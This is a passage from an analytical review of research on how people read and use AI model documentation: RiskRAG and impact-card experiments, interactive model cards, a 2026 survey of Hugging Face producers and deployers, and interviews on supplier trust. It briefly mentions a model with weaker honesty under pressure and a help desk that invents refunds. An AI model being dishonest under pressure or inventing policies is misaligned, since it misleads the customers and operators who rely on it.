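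The first test involved 50 AI developers, all men living in the United States. They imagined that they wanted to use a text-generating model in hiring, for example in a chatbot that helps filter applicants, and wrote an email asking their manager to approve it. They rated a RiskRAG report and the risk sections of an ordinary model card from 1 to 5. The report scored higher for covering a wide range of risks (4.46 against 3.40) and for offering clear ways to reduce them (4.08 against 3.08), and 74 per cent of the developers preferred it. It scored 4.27 against 4.04 for relevance to the task, a difference that could easily be chance. This is a little disappointing, since the tool links risks to uses in order to make them relevant.

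The second test came closer to a real decision. Thirty-eight developers, 40 designers and 37 media professionals each chose models for two jobs at a media company, describing photographs and subtitling speech. For each job, they first picked one of two models based on short descriptions. They then read the models' risk documentation and an account of a real incident, such as a speech model that invented violent language during pauses, and could change their choice. Everyone had RiskRAG reports for one job and ordinary risk sections for the other.

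Three of the researchers counted the risks and mitigations in each participant's explanation and graded its reasoning. Developers did significantly better on all three measures when they had the reports. Designers named more risks and reasoned better, but did not propose significantly more mitigations. The media professionals' improvement was too small to rule out chance, although 70 per cent of them preferred the reports, compared with 63 per cent of designers and 58 per cent of developers.

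This scoring probably overstates RiskRAG's benefit. A reader with a longer list of risks can name more of them without understanding the model any better, and some items on the list may be wrong. Rao and colleagues mention that the tool once listed creating misleading images as a risk of a model that could only read images. In an earlier check against popular cards, the tool recovered 75 per cent of the risks that developers had listed, but only 20 per cent of the risks it produced matched one of theirs. The team attributes the low match rate largely to gaps in the developers' cards, and found most of the extra risks relevant when they checked ten models by hand.

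Most participants changed their choice of model. Among developers, 82 per cent did so after reading a RiskRAG report and 76 per cent after reading ordinary risk sections. Among designers, the figures were 70 and 62 per cent. The sample was small, so those gaps amount to about two developers and three designers. Media professionals did not switch more often with the RiskRAG reports. The high rates for both kinds of document may owe a good deal to the incident, which everybody read about, or simply to participants being asked to reconsider.

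The researchers deliberately picked pairs of models with no right answer, so participants who changed their minds did not necessarily make a better choice. Participants also had to choose one of the two models, whereas the retailer can reject both.

Developers and media professionals felt less sure of their choice after reading the documentation. The average drop was larger with RiskRAG, but the interaction, which tests whether the two documents lowered confidence by different amounts, was not significant in any of the three groups. Rao and colleagues argue that RiskRAG in particular made people more cautious, but it is safer to conclude that reading about risks in either format made some people less confident.

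### A short card against a longer report

Three of the same researchers worked on a second experiment, which examined length and layout. *Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) compared a short, plainly worded card with a more descriptive report covering the same subjects. Both documents described an AI system in a particular use, with its benefits, risks, mitigations and data, so they were closer to something the retailer might write about its own help desk than to a developer's model card.

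The study used two imaginary systems for a shop, a supermarket checkout that recognises customers' faces and car park cameras that read number plates. The 235 participants were 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the public who matched the US population by age, sex and race. The developers and compliance experts emailed an ethics committee to recommend or oppose a system. Members of the public emailed whoever had installed it to thank them or ask them to remove it. Each participant wrote two emails, one about each system, using a card for one and a report for the other. Two researchers graded the emails from 1 to 5 without knowing which document the writer had used.

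| Group | Average grade, report | Average grade, card | Average time, report | Average time, card | Preferred the card |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 2.17 | 3.53 | 7 min 40 s | 6 min 5 s | 58% |
| Compliance experts | 2.31 | 3.59 | 9 min 55 s | 7 min 24 s | 58% |
| Members of the public | 1.91 | 2.92 | 6 min 34 s | 5 min 26 s | 70% |

The differences in grades were large. On average, members of the public who had the card wrote better emails than developers who had the report. Participants' self-rated expertise made no significant difference to their grades.

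However, graders rewarded specific, well-argued emails, so an email with a bad recommendation could still earn a high grade. They looked for risks, mitigations and a clear recommendation, and the card listed risks and mitigations side by side in a table, so a writer could almost follow the table row by row. The card also had coloured risk labels and charts, so its success cannot be credited to brevity alone.

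Bogucka and colleagues also summarise a 2023 experiment in which Vanessa Bracamonte and others showed non-experts shorter and longer model cards. Readers found the longer versions harder to understand, but the short version made them trust the AI slightly less. A developer might take that as an argument for longer cards, though slightly less trust could be healthy for a retailer about to use a model for conversations with customers.

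Some participants disliked the short card. One developer suspected that "there may be something missing in the big picture", and a compliance expert preferred the report because it allowed a thorough analysis. The researchers do not want cards to replace reports where an organisation needs detailed evidence that it complies with the rules.

### Working out what a model does

The earlier studies were smaller, and in most of them the researchers watched people more closely. For *Interactive Model Cards* (2022), Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues first showed several kinds of documentation to ten experts in machine learning, language technology and AI ethics. All ten doubted that an analyst without training in the field would understand a standard model card or know how to act on it.

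The team then recruited 20 such analysts, from banks, technology firms and other employers, and asked them to think aloud while exploring a card on Hugging Face. The card described a model with one simple task, labeling a piece of text as positive or negative. Almost half of the analysts could not correctly identify this task from the standard card. Four took the model for a general text classifier and could not predict its output. One mistook the name of the training dataset for the name of the model. Three of those who identified the task correctly were unsure of their answer.

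The confusion arose partly because the information was split between two cards, one for the base model and one for the fine-tuned version, as it often is for deployers of fine-tuned models. Such confusion is a more basic problem than misreading "low risk", because the retailer's manager can hardly judge a model's limits if she is wrong about what it does.

The analysts next tried an interactive card. They could type in their own sentences, disagree with the model's label and see how well the model performed on text mentioning different groups of people. The card began with a plain summary and warned readers when a group was too small for its result to be reliable. Eighteen of the 20 analysts found it easier to read and understand than the standard card, but all of them had seen the standard card first and already knew something about the model. Much of the benefit seems to have come from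 layout, wording and warnings, which a developer could also use in a non-interactive card.

Hugging Face also tried interactive cards, but they were less well received. For *User Studies*, part of its 2022 guidebook, the company surveyed eight people, including two engineers, a lawyer and an executive assistant, about three formats. They found an ordinary card concise, complete and readable. Most found an interactive card overwhelming. Its creator, Nazneen Rajani, also worked on the study with the 20 analysts. Several people suggested offering the interactive card to advanced readers in addition to a basic card.

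The same eight respondents said they would read a card's section on bias, risks and limitations second, and rated such material among the hardest parts to write. With so few respondents, this is at most weak evidence that readers turn to the risks early. Their reading order may also partly reflect the questionnaire, which listed the sections in a similar order.

### Designing a feature around someone else's model

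*Designerly Understanding* (Liao, Subramonyam and colleagues, 2023) studied 23 people who plan how customers will use a product. Most were designers, and 17 came from one large technology company. In the study's scenario, users of a social network were sharing articles they had not understood, and the network had already bought a model that summarises text by picking out three sentences. Participants had up to 25 minutes to design a feature with the model, using an adapted version of Microsoft's documentation and 20 sample articles with the model's summaries.

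Only five of the 23 participants said afterwards that they understood the model well. Participants struggled to work out what the documentation meant for their own users. It said, for instance, that the model did worse on unstructured articles, but a designer had to guess which users share such articles and what a bad summary would do to them. The researchers don't blame a lack of technical knowledge, because participants had little trouble following the text.

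Participants with little experience of designing for AI checked less than the others but were more likely to feel that they understood the model. Five of these six participants skipped the step of looking through several sample summaries, but three said that they understood the model well. Of the 17 more experienced participants, only two skipped the samples and only two felt that they understood the model well. Liao and colleagues caution against generalising from such small groups, but the pattern is worrying for anyone who tests documentation by asking readers whether it was clear.

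Some designers used the documentation as its writers would hope. One read that the model handled certain kinds of article badly but decided this did not matter, reasoning that people on a social network rarely share papers full of charts. Another limited the feature to longer articles. After the researchers handed out a list of possible harms, seven participants thought of harms specific to their own design, and participants often objected to using the model at all.

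Liao and colleagues conclude that documentation could also serve as a boundary object within a product team. Their evidence for this is thinner: they cite one designer who wondered whether some of the material might be useful to everybody. Each session involved a single participant, so no designer had to discuss the documentation with an engineer. The study shows designers adapting a document to their own work, which is part of what Star's definition requires, but it could not show two groups coordinating through it.

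### Which formats suit which readers

In both 2025 experiments, the least technical group liked the new format most. The media professionals had the strongest preference for RiskRAG but the weakest evidence of improvement, while developers, who were the most divided about it, improved clearly on every measure. A company that chose a template by vote could easily pick one that helps some of its readers very little.

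Non-experts seem to need a plain statement of what the model is for before anything else. The analysts had no such statement in the standard card and welcomed the one in the redesigned version, and several of Hugging Face's respondents said they wanted to know the model's task. Technical readers and compliance staff also worked faster and better from a short document, but many still wanted the long one. Participants and researchers in several of the studies proposed much the same solution, a simple first layer with more detail underneath.

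The evidence on interactive cards is less consistent. The analysts enjoyed the extra controls, while Hugging Face's survey respondents felt overwhelmed. This may be because the analysts had an hour, a demonstration and a researcher on hand, whereas the respondents only answered a survey. A shop manager reading a card alone is probably more like the survey respondents.

None of these comparisons involved anything like a 200-page system card. Even compliance experts took less than ten minutes, on average, to read Bogucka's "long" report and write an email about it. Most of the models also had fairly narrow uses, such as transcribing speech or summarising articles. A short first layer would probably help readers of Anthropic's or OpenAI's documents even more, but these studies didn't test this.

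### Reading on request

Bogucka and colleagues included attention checks in their survey, such as an instruction to choose "Blue" when asked for a favourite colour. They also stopped participants from pasting in text. These precautions are sensible in an experiment, but they exclude much of what happens in an office, where the retailer's compliance officer can skim the document, reuse last year's email or ask a chatbot for a summary.

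One analyst in the interactive card study said they "would lose patience after 30-40 seconds" if it took a lot of effort to find what they were looking for. The analyst received $125 for the hour-long session. Interviews and observation at work are needed to learn how people read these documents when nobody is paying them to.

Participants in laboratory studies also don't face the consequences of their decisions. They could recommend face recognition without having to install it, or reject a model without having to explain the delay to a sales director. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that their one-off, controlled experiments provide little evidence about what happens over months of use. Participants also could not report mistakes to a model's developer, so the experiments provide no evidence on whether developers correct their model cards in response.

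Winecoff and Bogen (2024), in *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation*, reviewed proposals for AI documentation and research on how people use it. They classed 11 of the publications as laboratory studies of practitioners and seven as studies in real workplaces, and regarded neither kind as inherently better. Some of the laboratory studies are about people writing documentation, such as a test of DocML, a tool for writing model cards. Across the publications they reviewed, they found little evidence directly linking documentation to better governance.

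### From noticing a risk to acting on it

In her doctoral dissertation, *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, Boyd (2020) studied "ethical sensitivity", which she defines as a person's propensity to notice, analyse and act on the socially important aspects of their work. Laboratory studies have found much more noticing than acting.

Designers who read RiskRAG reports named more risks but did not offer significantly more ways to reduce them. One wrote, "I'll proceed cautiously", which is reasonable but too vague for an engineer to implement. The suggestions in the reports can be nearly as vague. In one example from Rao and colleagues, the remedy for inappropriate suggestions is to "filter the outputs of the model for irrelevant or inappropriate suggestions". A retailer using the model would still have to decide what counts as inappropriate, who will write the filter and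 what the customer sees when it blocks an answer.

Crisan's analysts had trouble even with the warnings meant to guide action. "How would I know what [is] unintended?" one asked about the section on unintended uses. Another said people could take "bias" as a technical term related to overfitting, when a model fits its training data too closely, rather than as a reference to discrimination. Only four of the 20 said the card's built-in examples on sensitive subjects could start a discussion. Crisan and colleagues conclude that information on unintended uses, ethics and safety is too ambiguous to act on. Two analysts did not want more guidance on these subjects because they feared it would give people a false sense of security.

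The designers in Liao's study got furthest, perhaps because they were asked for a design rather than an opinion. Nine of them planned to treat different kinds of article or summary differently, for example by blocking bad summaries or adding a warning, but they ran into practical problems. A designer who wants to summarise news but not opinion pieces needs a way to tell them apart, possibly a second model. The documentation did not describe how the model handled opinion pieces, so the designer who proposed this rule had no test result to support it and guessed from a few sample summaries.

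In an experiment published in 2021, Boyd gave machine-learning engineers a problematic set of training data. Some also had a datasheet, which describes how a dataset was created and what its limits are. According to Winecoff and Bogen, engineers with the datasheet were more likely to raise ethical concerns without prompting. Those without it often recognised similar problems once the researcher asked. Both groups struggled to form a concrete plan of action.

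Liao and colleagues describe the same experiment more favourably, saying it shows that careful datasheets can help engineers understand ethical problems and make decisions about them. The two accounts are compatible if the engineers could decide that something was wrong without knowing how to fix it. In her paper's title, Boyd claims only that datasheets help engineers "notice and understand" such issues.

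A question from the researcher was often enough to make Boyd's engineers who had no datasheet see the problem. Whatever documentation the retailer has, a colleague there who asks "What could go wrong here?" before launch might therefore achieve some of what the datasheet did. She would then need to ask who will fix any problem this reveals, because neither the datasheet nor the researcher's question led Boyd's engineers to settle that.

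## A 2026 survey of model producers and consumers

Laboratory studies show how people read a document, but not whether its writers and readers expect the same things from it. In July 2026, Adekunle Ajibode and four colleagues published a survey in which they asked both groups the same core questions. The respondents were 50 "producers" (developers) who publish language models on Hugging Face and 95 "consumers" (deployers) on the software-sharing site GitHub who reuse such models.

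The main finding is that producers and consumers rely on the same documents but disagree about where particular facts belong. The team concludes that information is often misplaced rather than missing. If so, the problem is fairly easy to fix, since moving a test result takes less work than running a test. But some of the disagreement may come from the survey's answer options, because two of them, "README" and "model card", are the same file on Hugging Face.

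### Who answered

The team recruited people first by random sampling, then by selecting those who had been active recently. They invited 697 developers and 1,838 deployers, and about 7 per cent of the developers and 5 per cent of the deployers answered. Nearly half of the recipients never opened the email. Among those who opened it, roughly 13 per cent of developers and 10 per cent of deployers responded.

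People with bad experiences may have been more likely to reply. The team doubts that this distorted the results much, because many deployers were neutral about how easy it is to choose a model. The team reports this neutral group as 51.4 per cent in one place and 37.9 per cent in another. These figures could both describe the same 36 people, first as a share of the roughly 70 deployers who answered the question and then as a share of all 95. Several other results also seem to be based on answers from about 40 developers and 70 deployers, so one developer's answer can change a percentage by about 2.5 points.

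### What each side looks for and worries about

When choosing a model, 47.5 per cent of developers and 37.5 per cent of deployers rated the quality of its documentation as critical. Documentation quality ranked second for deployers, after model size, and third for developers, after size and disclosure of the base model. The ten-point gap could easily be due to chance. Many developers build on other people's models and so read documentation too, which may explain why they cared about it at least as much as deployers did.

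Few developers or deployers rated the reputation of a model's maker as critical. Yet 48.0 per cent of developers and 24.2 per cent of deployers rely on reputation to confirm which base model they are working with. Only 24.0 per cent of developers and 14.7 per cent of deployers inspect the model itself.

The team also asked respondents to pick their three main worries about reusing a model from a list of 11. These are some of the results, in percentages:

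| Worry | Developers | Deployers |
|---|---|---|
| Performance below what the developer claimed | 32.0 | 42.1 |
| Incomplete or unclear documentation | 18.0 | 31.6 |
| Results that nobody can reproduce | 28.0 | 25.3 |
| Breach of a licence | 14.0 | 23.2 |
| Hidden bias in the output | 32.0 | 20.0 |
| Problems with the training data | 32.0 | 20.0 |
| Security weaknesses | 22.0 | 18.9 |

The gap on documentation is only suggestive. If both groups were equally worried about documentation, samples of this size would still differ by at least that much about one time in twelve.

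In their own words, developers complained mostly about models that would not work with their hardware or software. Deployers complained about gaps in the documents and disappointing results. One deployer had found that "many models did not match the performance that the official docs claimed". The team sums up the two concerns as "does it run" and "does it work". The retailer has the second concern, which for its help desk includes whether the model invents refunds. The list of worries did not include dangerous output or misuse, so the survey shows little about how either side reads a developer's safety tests.

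### One file with two names

The team asked developers where they put each of 20 kinds of information, and asked deployers where they expect to find it. For each kind, they used a chi-square test to check whether the two groups' answers differed by more than chance would explain. The answers differed significantly for 16 of the 20, with medium to large effects, whereas chance alone would produce about one significant difference in 20 tests.

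The survey report describes three cases in detail:

| Information | Developers' main answer | Deployers' main answer |
|---|---|---|
| Model name | Name of the Hugging Face repository (56.1%) | Model card (40.6%) |
| Training settings | README (67.5%) | Training configuration file (42.0%) |
| Evaluation results | README (65.0%) | Model card (37.7%) |

The apparent mismatch in the last row may arise because Hugging Face displays the README as the model card. According to Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, a guide for people who publish there, the "Edit model card" button opens README.md. A developer types test results into a file called README and a deployer reads them on a page labelled "Model card", so the two could give different survey answers while referring to the same sentence.

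The main answers alone are not enough to determine how much of the gap is due to naming. Suppose 27 per cent of deployers chose "README" for evaluation results and no developer chose "model card". Counting the two names as one place would then close the gap, with 65 per cent on both sides. If no deployer chose "README", the gap would still be at least 27 points. Testing this properly would require merging the two answers and repeating all 20 comparisons.

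Naming can't explain the difference in the row on training settings, because an engineer can load a configuration file directly into a program but has to copy settings from a README by hand. The row on model names also shows a real difference, but it is harmless because anyone who opens the card has already found the repository.

Deployers also disagreed with one another. In all three cases, only about 40 per cent of deployers chose their group's most popular answer, while 56 to 68 per cent of developers chose theirs. Even if a developer moved every fact to the place deployers chose most often, most deployers would still expect to find it somewhere else.

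### Two files with one name

The deployers came from GitHub, where almost every project has a README, but the README is seldom a model card. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) searched GitHub for model cards and found only 24 suitable repositories. Some deployers may therefore have taken "README" to mean the file on GitHub and "model card" to mean the page on Hugging Face, which are separate documents when a model is hosted on both sites.

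An earlier study by several of the same researchers, *On the synchronization between Hugging Face pre-trained language models* (Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues, 2025), suggests how the two can come to differ. It compared the change histories of 904 popular models with those of the 325 GitHub projects behind them. Changes on Hugging Face followed those on GitHub by 15.82 days on average. In the most common pattern, found in 39.4 per cent of the projects, activity on the two sites overlapped little, and work often stopped on one while continuing on the other.

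These figures show when changes happened but not whether the same correction reached both sites, so they don't show how often the two READMEs contradict each other. One contradiction arose in July and August 2020, when the developer of an Indonesian language model made updates on GitHub, including to the model card, but left the Hugging Face copy unchanged. When the developer resumed work on Hugging Face in September, they carried over mainly configuration and model files, and some of the information on the page stayed out of date.

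This problem probably affects a minority of models. Ajibode and Bangash's team searched 388,444 models and found that only 8.27 per cent had a card linking to a matching GitHub project. The true share with a GitHub counterpart is higher, because the team found projects by hand for 698 of 971 popular models without such a link.

A shared object can still work when people call it by different names. If the retailer's engineer complains that a test result isn't in the model card, and the developer replies that it's in the README, a link settles the matter. In Carlile's terms, this is only a difference of vocabulary. Using the same name for two files is more dangerous, because the developer can correct one file while the engineer reads the other, and both will believe they have checked "the README".

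Evaluation results can now also appear outside the model card. Hugging Face's *Evaluation Results* describes a folder of separate score files, which the site displays on the model's page. Anyone can propose a score, and it appears with a "community" badge even before the developer accepts it. Hugging Face launched this feature in February 2026, according to the EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face*. Beside the card, a deployer may therefore see a test result that the developer neither produced nor reported.

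### Misplaced or missing?

The survey's other results fit badly with the conclusion that information is mostly misplaced, because much of what deployers cannot find was presumably never documented. Only 22.0 per cent of developers said they fully document more than 80 per cent of the models they release. Lack of time was the main barrier, with 64.1 per cent saying it often or always stopped them, followed by the difficulty of recording every technical detail, at 38.5 per cent. Only 12.8 per cent said competition stopped them as often.

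Questions that people post on Hugging Face support this reading. In *Answering User Questions about Machine Learning Models through Standardized Model Cards*, Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2025) examined 419 questions from a random sample of discussions about models. They judged that 178 of them (42.5 per cent) asked for something that belongs in a standard model card. Only 22 questions already had an answer in the card when the person asked. That number should have been much larger if misplacement within the card were the main problem.

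The comparison isn't conclusive, because Toma and colleagues checked earlier versions of the cards but not every paper, configuration file and GitHub page that might have contained an answer. People who found an answer also had no reason to post a question. But it makes little difference to the retailer whether a fact is missing or is in a file that nobody at the shop would think to open.

None of the 178 questions fell under ethical considerations or caveats. Users asked about training, licences, data and intended uses, and ten questions were about out-of-scope uses. Users may have had no worries about safety, or they may not have thought a discussion page was the place to raise them.

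### What deployers do about the gaps

When documentation falls short, deployers said they compare the card with the GitHub project, papers and other sources, test the model themselves (for instance, to find out how much memory it needs), or ask other users. If they are still unsure, many drop the model. One said, "If the uncertainty remains, I avoid using the model for production-like reuse", and would keep it only as a baseline for experiments.

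Toma and colleagues collected 11,278 discussions containing questions. About 43 per cent received a reply within a day, about 26 per cent received one later, and 31 per cent never received one. Discussions in which the model's provider took part had a median of two replies, while those without the provider typically had none.

Testing is more dependable but takes the deployer time, and a small test can miss rare failures. If the help desk invents a refund in one of every 500 conversations, a test of 50 conversations has about a 90% chance of missing the problem.

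Despite all this, 40 per cent of the deployers who answered said that choosing a model was easy, and only 8.6 per cent said it was hard. The survey team attributes the 40 per cent to deployers having developed good workarounds, but some may have found the documents good enough for what they were building.

### Tracing a model's ancestry

A deployer who finds a fine-tuned model often also needs the base model's documents, and perhaps those of the model before that. Only 27.9 per cent of developers and 31.4 per cent of deployers had managed to trace a model further back than its immediate parent. Both groups cited legal compliance as a reason for tracing models. Developers also wanted to confirm where a model came from, while deployers wanted to know whether it was reliable and whether its data was biased.

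More than half of the developers and 42.1 per cent of the deployers said that the necessary information was scattered across different sites. 40.0 per cent of developers and 45.3 per cent of deployers said that the base model's creators had not documented it. Hugging Face's model card has a field for the base model, and the site displays the relationship on the model's page. If the software firm selling the help desk had filled in this field, the retailer would at least know whose safety tests to look up.

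### What each side would change

Developers and deployers both wanted a standard way of naming models, but otherwise their top choices differed. Developers chose compulsory version numbers that indicate what kind of change a release contains, and a diagram of each model's ancestry. Deployers chose a compulsory model card template and a requirement that developers declare the models and training resources they depend on. Broadly, developers preferred measures that make releases easier to manage, while deployers wanted more disclosure to be required.

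One deployer argued for the template by saying, "HF already has a model card format, enforcing it is a small step." Enforcement might be technically simple, but nearly all popular models already have a card, and the more common problem is empty sections. Hugging Face already has a button that fills a new card with placeholders, and the audit by Rao and colleagues found tens of thousands of risk sections where developers had left the placeholders in place.

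Wu and colleagues suggest that platforms check for missing sections on limitations and intended use. This would take little effort and could catch placeholders if the platform searched for their exact wording, but it would miss stock disclaimers, as a keyword count does. Automation may also help developers who lack time. Hugging Face's *Model(s) Release Checklist* now offers a tool that lets a coding agent write the card and upload the model. But if the developer never tested whether the model invents shop policies, the agent will have no result to report.

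Respondents were warier of measures that would add work. Sixty per cent of developers and 34.7 per cent of deployers expected resistance to a compulsory machine-readable format for recording what went into a model. One developer compared tracking every data source to trying "to count every grain of sand on a beach". Many also expected resistance to requiring all versions of a model to share one repository. Hugging Face's checklist instead recommends a separate repository for each variant.

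### The survey against the four checks

The survey is the best evidence so far on the first check, whether both sides use the document. Deployers say they reject models for lack of information, a decision that a better card could change. Developers read other people's cards when they choose a base model, but the survey provides much less evidence that they use their own cards after release to answer customers or plan the next version.

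The survey also gives some support for the second check, whether each side adapts the document to its own work. A developer may use the base-model entry to confirm where a model came from, while a deployer may use the same entry to judge whether the model is reliable enough to use. Deployers also run small tests to fill gaps in a card. However, respondents were describing their own habits, and some probably check less when they are busy than they reported.

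Evidence that corrections reach the developer is weak. Some deployers post questions, but a developer learns nothing from a deployer who switches to another model without saying why. The survey covered how people find, document, trace and govern models, but not what happens to a model card after a complaint. In Toma and colleagues' data, many complaints get no answer.

The survey also does not show that developers and deployers can act together successfully when they interpret documentation differently, because the 50 developers and 95 deployers were not working together. They answered about models in general, and few worked for large firms. All of them worked with open models, whose files an engineer can download and inspect. The retailer buying access to Claude Fable does not get these files, but it may have a contract and a salesperson to call. To apply the fourth check, researchers would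 need to study the developer and a deployer of the same model.

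## Interviews with people who choose and deploy models

A survey can show that deployers rate documentation as important, and an interviewer can also ask what they did when they last chose a model. Practitioners often describe glancing at a document and then asking somebody about it, or trusting a model because they trust the company that sells it. Either habit could lead someone who values documentation to read very little of it.

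### What documentation could do

Winecoff and Bogen, of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil society organisation in Washington, compared 37 proposals for documenting AI with 22 studies that contained evidence from practice or experiments. They identified four ways in which documentation might improve how organisations govern AI:

- It could inform people downstream. A deployer who knows a model's intended use and limits can choose a suitable one and add the right safeguards.
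- It could help teams with different expertise talk to each other about risks.
- It could prompt the people who write or read it to think about ethical harms and do something about them.
- It could improve development and governance more generally, for example by preserving knowledge when staff leave or by giving auditors something to check.

There is little evidence that documentation improves governance. Most of the studies looked at a single point in time, so they couldn't show whether a company's documents became more useful as people worked with them. Winecoff and Bogen picked publications for their relevance, without fixed rules for inclusion, so their totals are not a complete count of the field.

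The hope that documents will start conversations appeals to the retailer, because a conversation could make up for gaps in the card. Winecoff and Bogen suggest that even an incomplete document can give readers enough of an overview to work out what else they need to know and ask the developer better questions. This depends on the developer being willing to answer.

### A glance, then a meeting

Winecoff and Bogen say that many AI practitioners only skim documentation before asking for a meeting. In 2022, Heger, Marquis and colleagues reported the same habit in *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners’ Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata*, which draws on interviews with 14 practitioners at one large technology company. A data scientist there complained that most people "glance at the wiki page" and then set up a meeting rather than bother to read the rest.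 Other participants admitted to relying on colleagues in the same way. One had inherited a project from a man about to retire, and tried to get as much information out of him as possible before he left.

The research was about datasets, and mainly about the people who create them. Readers kept interrupting the data scientist who complained, and who wanted documentation partly to stop this. From this point of view, a request for a meeting means that the document has failed. Winecoff and Bogen cite the same habit as a sign that documents can start useful conversations. Both may be right, since asking what a column heading means wastes everybody's time, but asking whether the data suit a new purpose does not.

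Heger's participants mostly wanted to know whether the company's privacy rules allowed them to use a dataset. They thought less about whether they should use it and what might go wrong. The retailer's compliance officer would be doing much the same if she looked up a model's licence and skipped its limitations.

These practitioners also had sources that outsiders lack, including the code that produced a dataset, which several considered the best record of it. Missing documents still caused problems for one team, which had developed a model with data of undocumented origin. A member said of the data that "it's useless just because there was no documentation on it".

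Winecoff and Bogen add that designers and other user-experience professionals would often rather talk to data scientists than rely on documents alone. They cite a study in which Liao and colleagues gave designers a summarising model to work with. But Liao and colleagues chose to study ready-made models because designers may have little or no access to the models' developers. The preference is therefore good evidence that readers want to talk to developers, but not that they have access to them.

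Winecoff and Bogen don't say how many of the studies stayed within one organisation, so it is hard to tell how often the research looks across companies. At least two of the seven workplace studies stayed within one, Heger's and Google's research on Data Cards. Winecoff and Bogen acknowledge that this matters, because a team that deploys another organisation's model will usually find it difficult or impossible to reach the original developers to clear up a confusing passage.

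Complaints about documentation extend beyond one firm. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* cites a study of 45 practitioners in 28 organisations, who named documentation as one of the biggest challenges in building and deploying machine-learning systems. The study found that the documentation of public datasets was "never sufficient for model teams to understand the data".

### Trusting the supplier

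*Unpacking Trust Dynamics in the LLM Supply Chain* (Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of interviews across company boundaries, with 71 people in 12 private organisations that develop, adapt or use language models. A preliminary version, *An Empirical Exploration of Trust Dynamics in LLM Supply Chains* (Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues, 2024), gave the number of organisations as ten. The interviewers asked people about their daily work and their dealings with others in the chain, and pursued the subject of trust only when it came up.

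The team interpreted the answers using a standard scheme from organisational psychology, in which trust depends on three qualities. Ability is competence at the task. Benevolence is wanting to do right by the person who trusts you, apart from any profit motive. Integrity is keeping to principles that this person accepts. A customer can't observe these qualities directly and has to infer them from signs.

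Suppliers hired researchers, published papers and announced collaborations with other organisations, which suggested ability. Their contracts, published principles for responsible AI, review boards and continuing technical support suggested benevolence and integrity. They publicised these efforts to customers through marketing campaigns.

Past dealings with a supplier mattered a great deal. An engineer who sets up suppliers' systems at a customer organisation said they would not feel comfortable with a supplier's new language model if they had not built a good relationship with that supplier over years of using its other software. Five product managers at customer organisations were reassured that another organisation already trusted the same service or supplier, or was using a language model at all. One of them also trusted their own employer to have looked into the model properly, and believed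 that the employer trusted the supplier.

Balayn and colleagues do not rank these signs, so the study doesn't show whether a document counts for more or less than a reputation. The clearest example of a document that mattered is a white paper in which one supplier explained how it had developed its model. A consultant at that company said the paper had helped customers see the benefits, and that being unable to explain the model would have greatly hurt the effort to win over one of them. This is a seller's account of a successful sale, and we don't learn who on the customer's side read the paper or whether it changed how they used the model.

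The sample also calls for some caution. Of the 71 participants, 48 worked for two model providers and 19 for organisations that used the models. (The others were two people at a data supplier and two independent users.) Several remarks about why customers trust their suppliers therefore came from the suppliers' own staff. The researchers, some of whom worked at the business software company ServiceNow, recruited through their professional networks, which probably made it harder to find customers who had left a supplier.

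Two thirds of the customer organisations in the study expressed distrust of language models, and those in banking, insurance and pharmaceuticals worried about privacy and errors. Twelve participants said they would trust a system only if they trusted both its technical properties and the organisations behind it.

Practitioners were already relying on suppliers' names before the current models were released. Jiang, Synovic and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 practitioners for *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse in the Hugging Face*, when the Hub had little more than 60,000 models. Participants commonly chose models from leading technology companies such as Google and Meta, explaining that "the datasets are carefully cleaned" and that the models were easy to fine-tune. They seem to have inferred from the company's name that the data was clean, though a model card could have described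 how the developer cleaned it.

Jiang's participants were hardly typical deployers, because the team had looked for the users who contributed the most models to the Hub. Everyone interviewed had published at least four models, and one had published 2,500. Even people with that much experience used a company's name to judge its data, so it is understandable that the retailer's manager did too.

### What a good relationship can hide

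The retailer has good reason to consider a supplier's reputation, since it can't repeat Anthropic's tests and a large supplier has a lot to lose from a public failure. But risks vary between models from the same supplier. A shop that had been happy with an earlier Claude model could have learned about Fable 5.1's weaker honesty under pressure from the system card, but not from its experience with the earlier model.

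Some of Balayn's participants had seen this kind of mistake. An AI researcher at one of the companies said that some product managers and customers did not realise how often the models and the software around them changed, so they never reconsidered their trust after an update. Misunderstanding could also make people too suspicious. One customer distrusted a service because the language model's output had problems, not realising that a filter elsewhere in the system could catch them.

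The chains were also long, with more than five organisations and at least 20 people, and nobody could form a well-founded opinion of them all. A product manager at a supplier said people tended to assume that a problem was "someone else's problem down the line", so nobody dealt with it.

An employee who helped customers set up one supplier's service gave the example of customers who got early access to versions that were more likely to have faults. Ideally, either the customer or the supplier would have explained all the limits to the people testing the service. The supplier had no time to do this in the test sessions, so it relied on the customer. If the retailer joined such a programme, the supplier might assume that the shop had briefed its staff, while the shop assumed that the supplier would mention anything important in the session. This could happen even if both companies had a document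 that described the limits well.

Balayn and colleagues noted in the preliminary version of their paper that an organisation might buy a language model to keep up with competitors even though it knows the model is not yet trustworthy. A frank list of limitations would not stop that purchase, but it could help the buyer decide which tasks not to use the model for, if someone read it after the contract was signed.

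### Trying the product out

Deployers can also gather information themselves. For *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners between February and May 2025 about how they evaluate products built on language models. Most used a large developer's model through an API, a connection that lets one program use another over the internet, and had not trained their own. They included designers, engineers, data scientists and marketing staff at companies ranging from start-ups to some of the largest in the United States. Some of their products, such as chatbots that answer employees' questions, resembled the retailer's help desk.

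The team found ten ways of evaluating a product. The most informal was the "vibe check", in which people try the system and judge whether the answers seem right. Van der Maden and colleagues defend it as a necessary response to models whose output varies and whose quality depends heavily on context, and they want researchers to help practitioners make such checks more systematic. Earlier research they cite found practitioners calling standard benchmarks "useless" for their own products, which is a problem for developers who fill their model cards with benchmark scores.

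The paper takes its title from a separate problem that teams had with testing. They collected results but couldn't use them to make improvements, because they couldn't tell whether a failure came from the prompt, the model, or the retrieval system that looks up information for the model.

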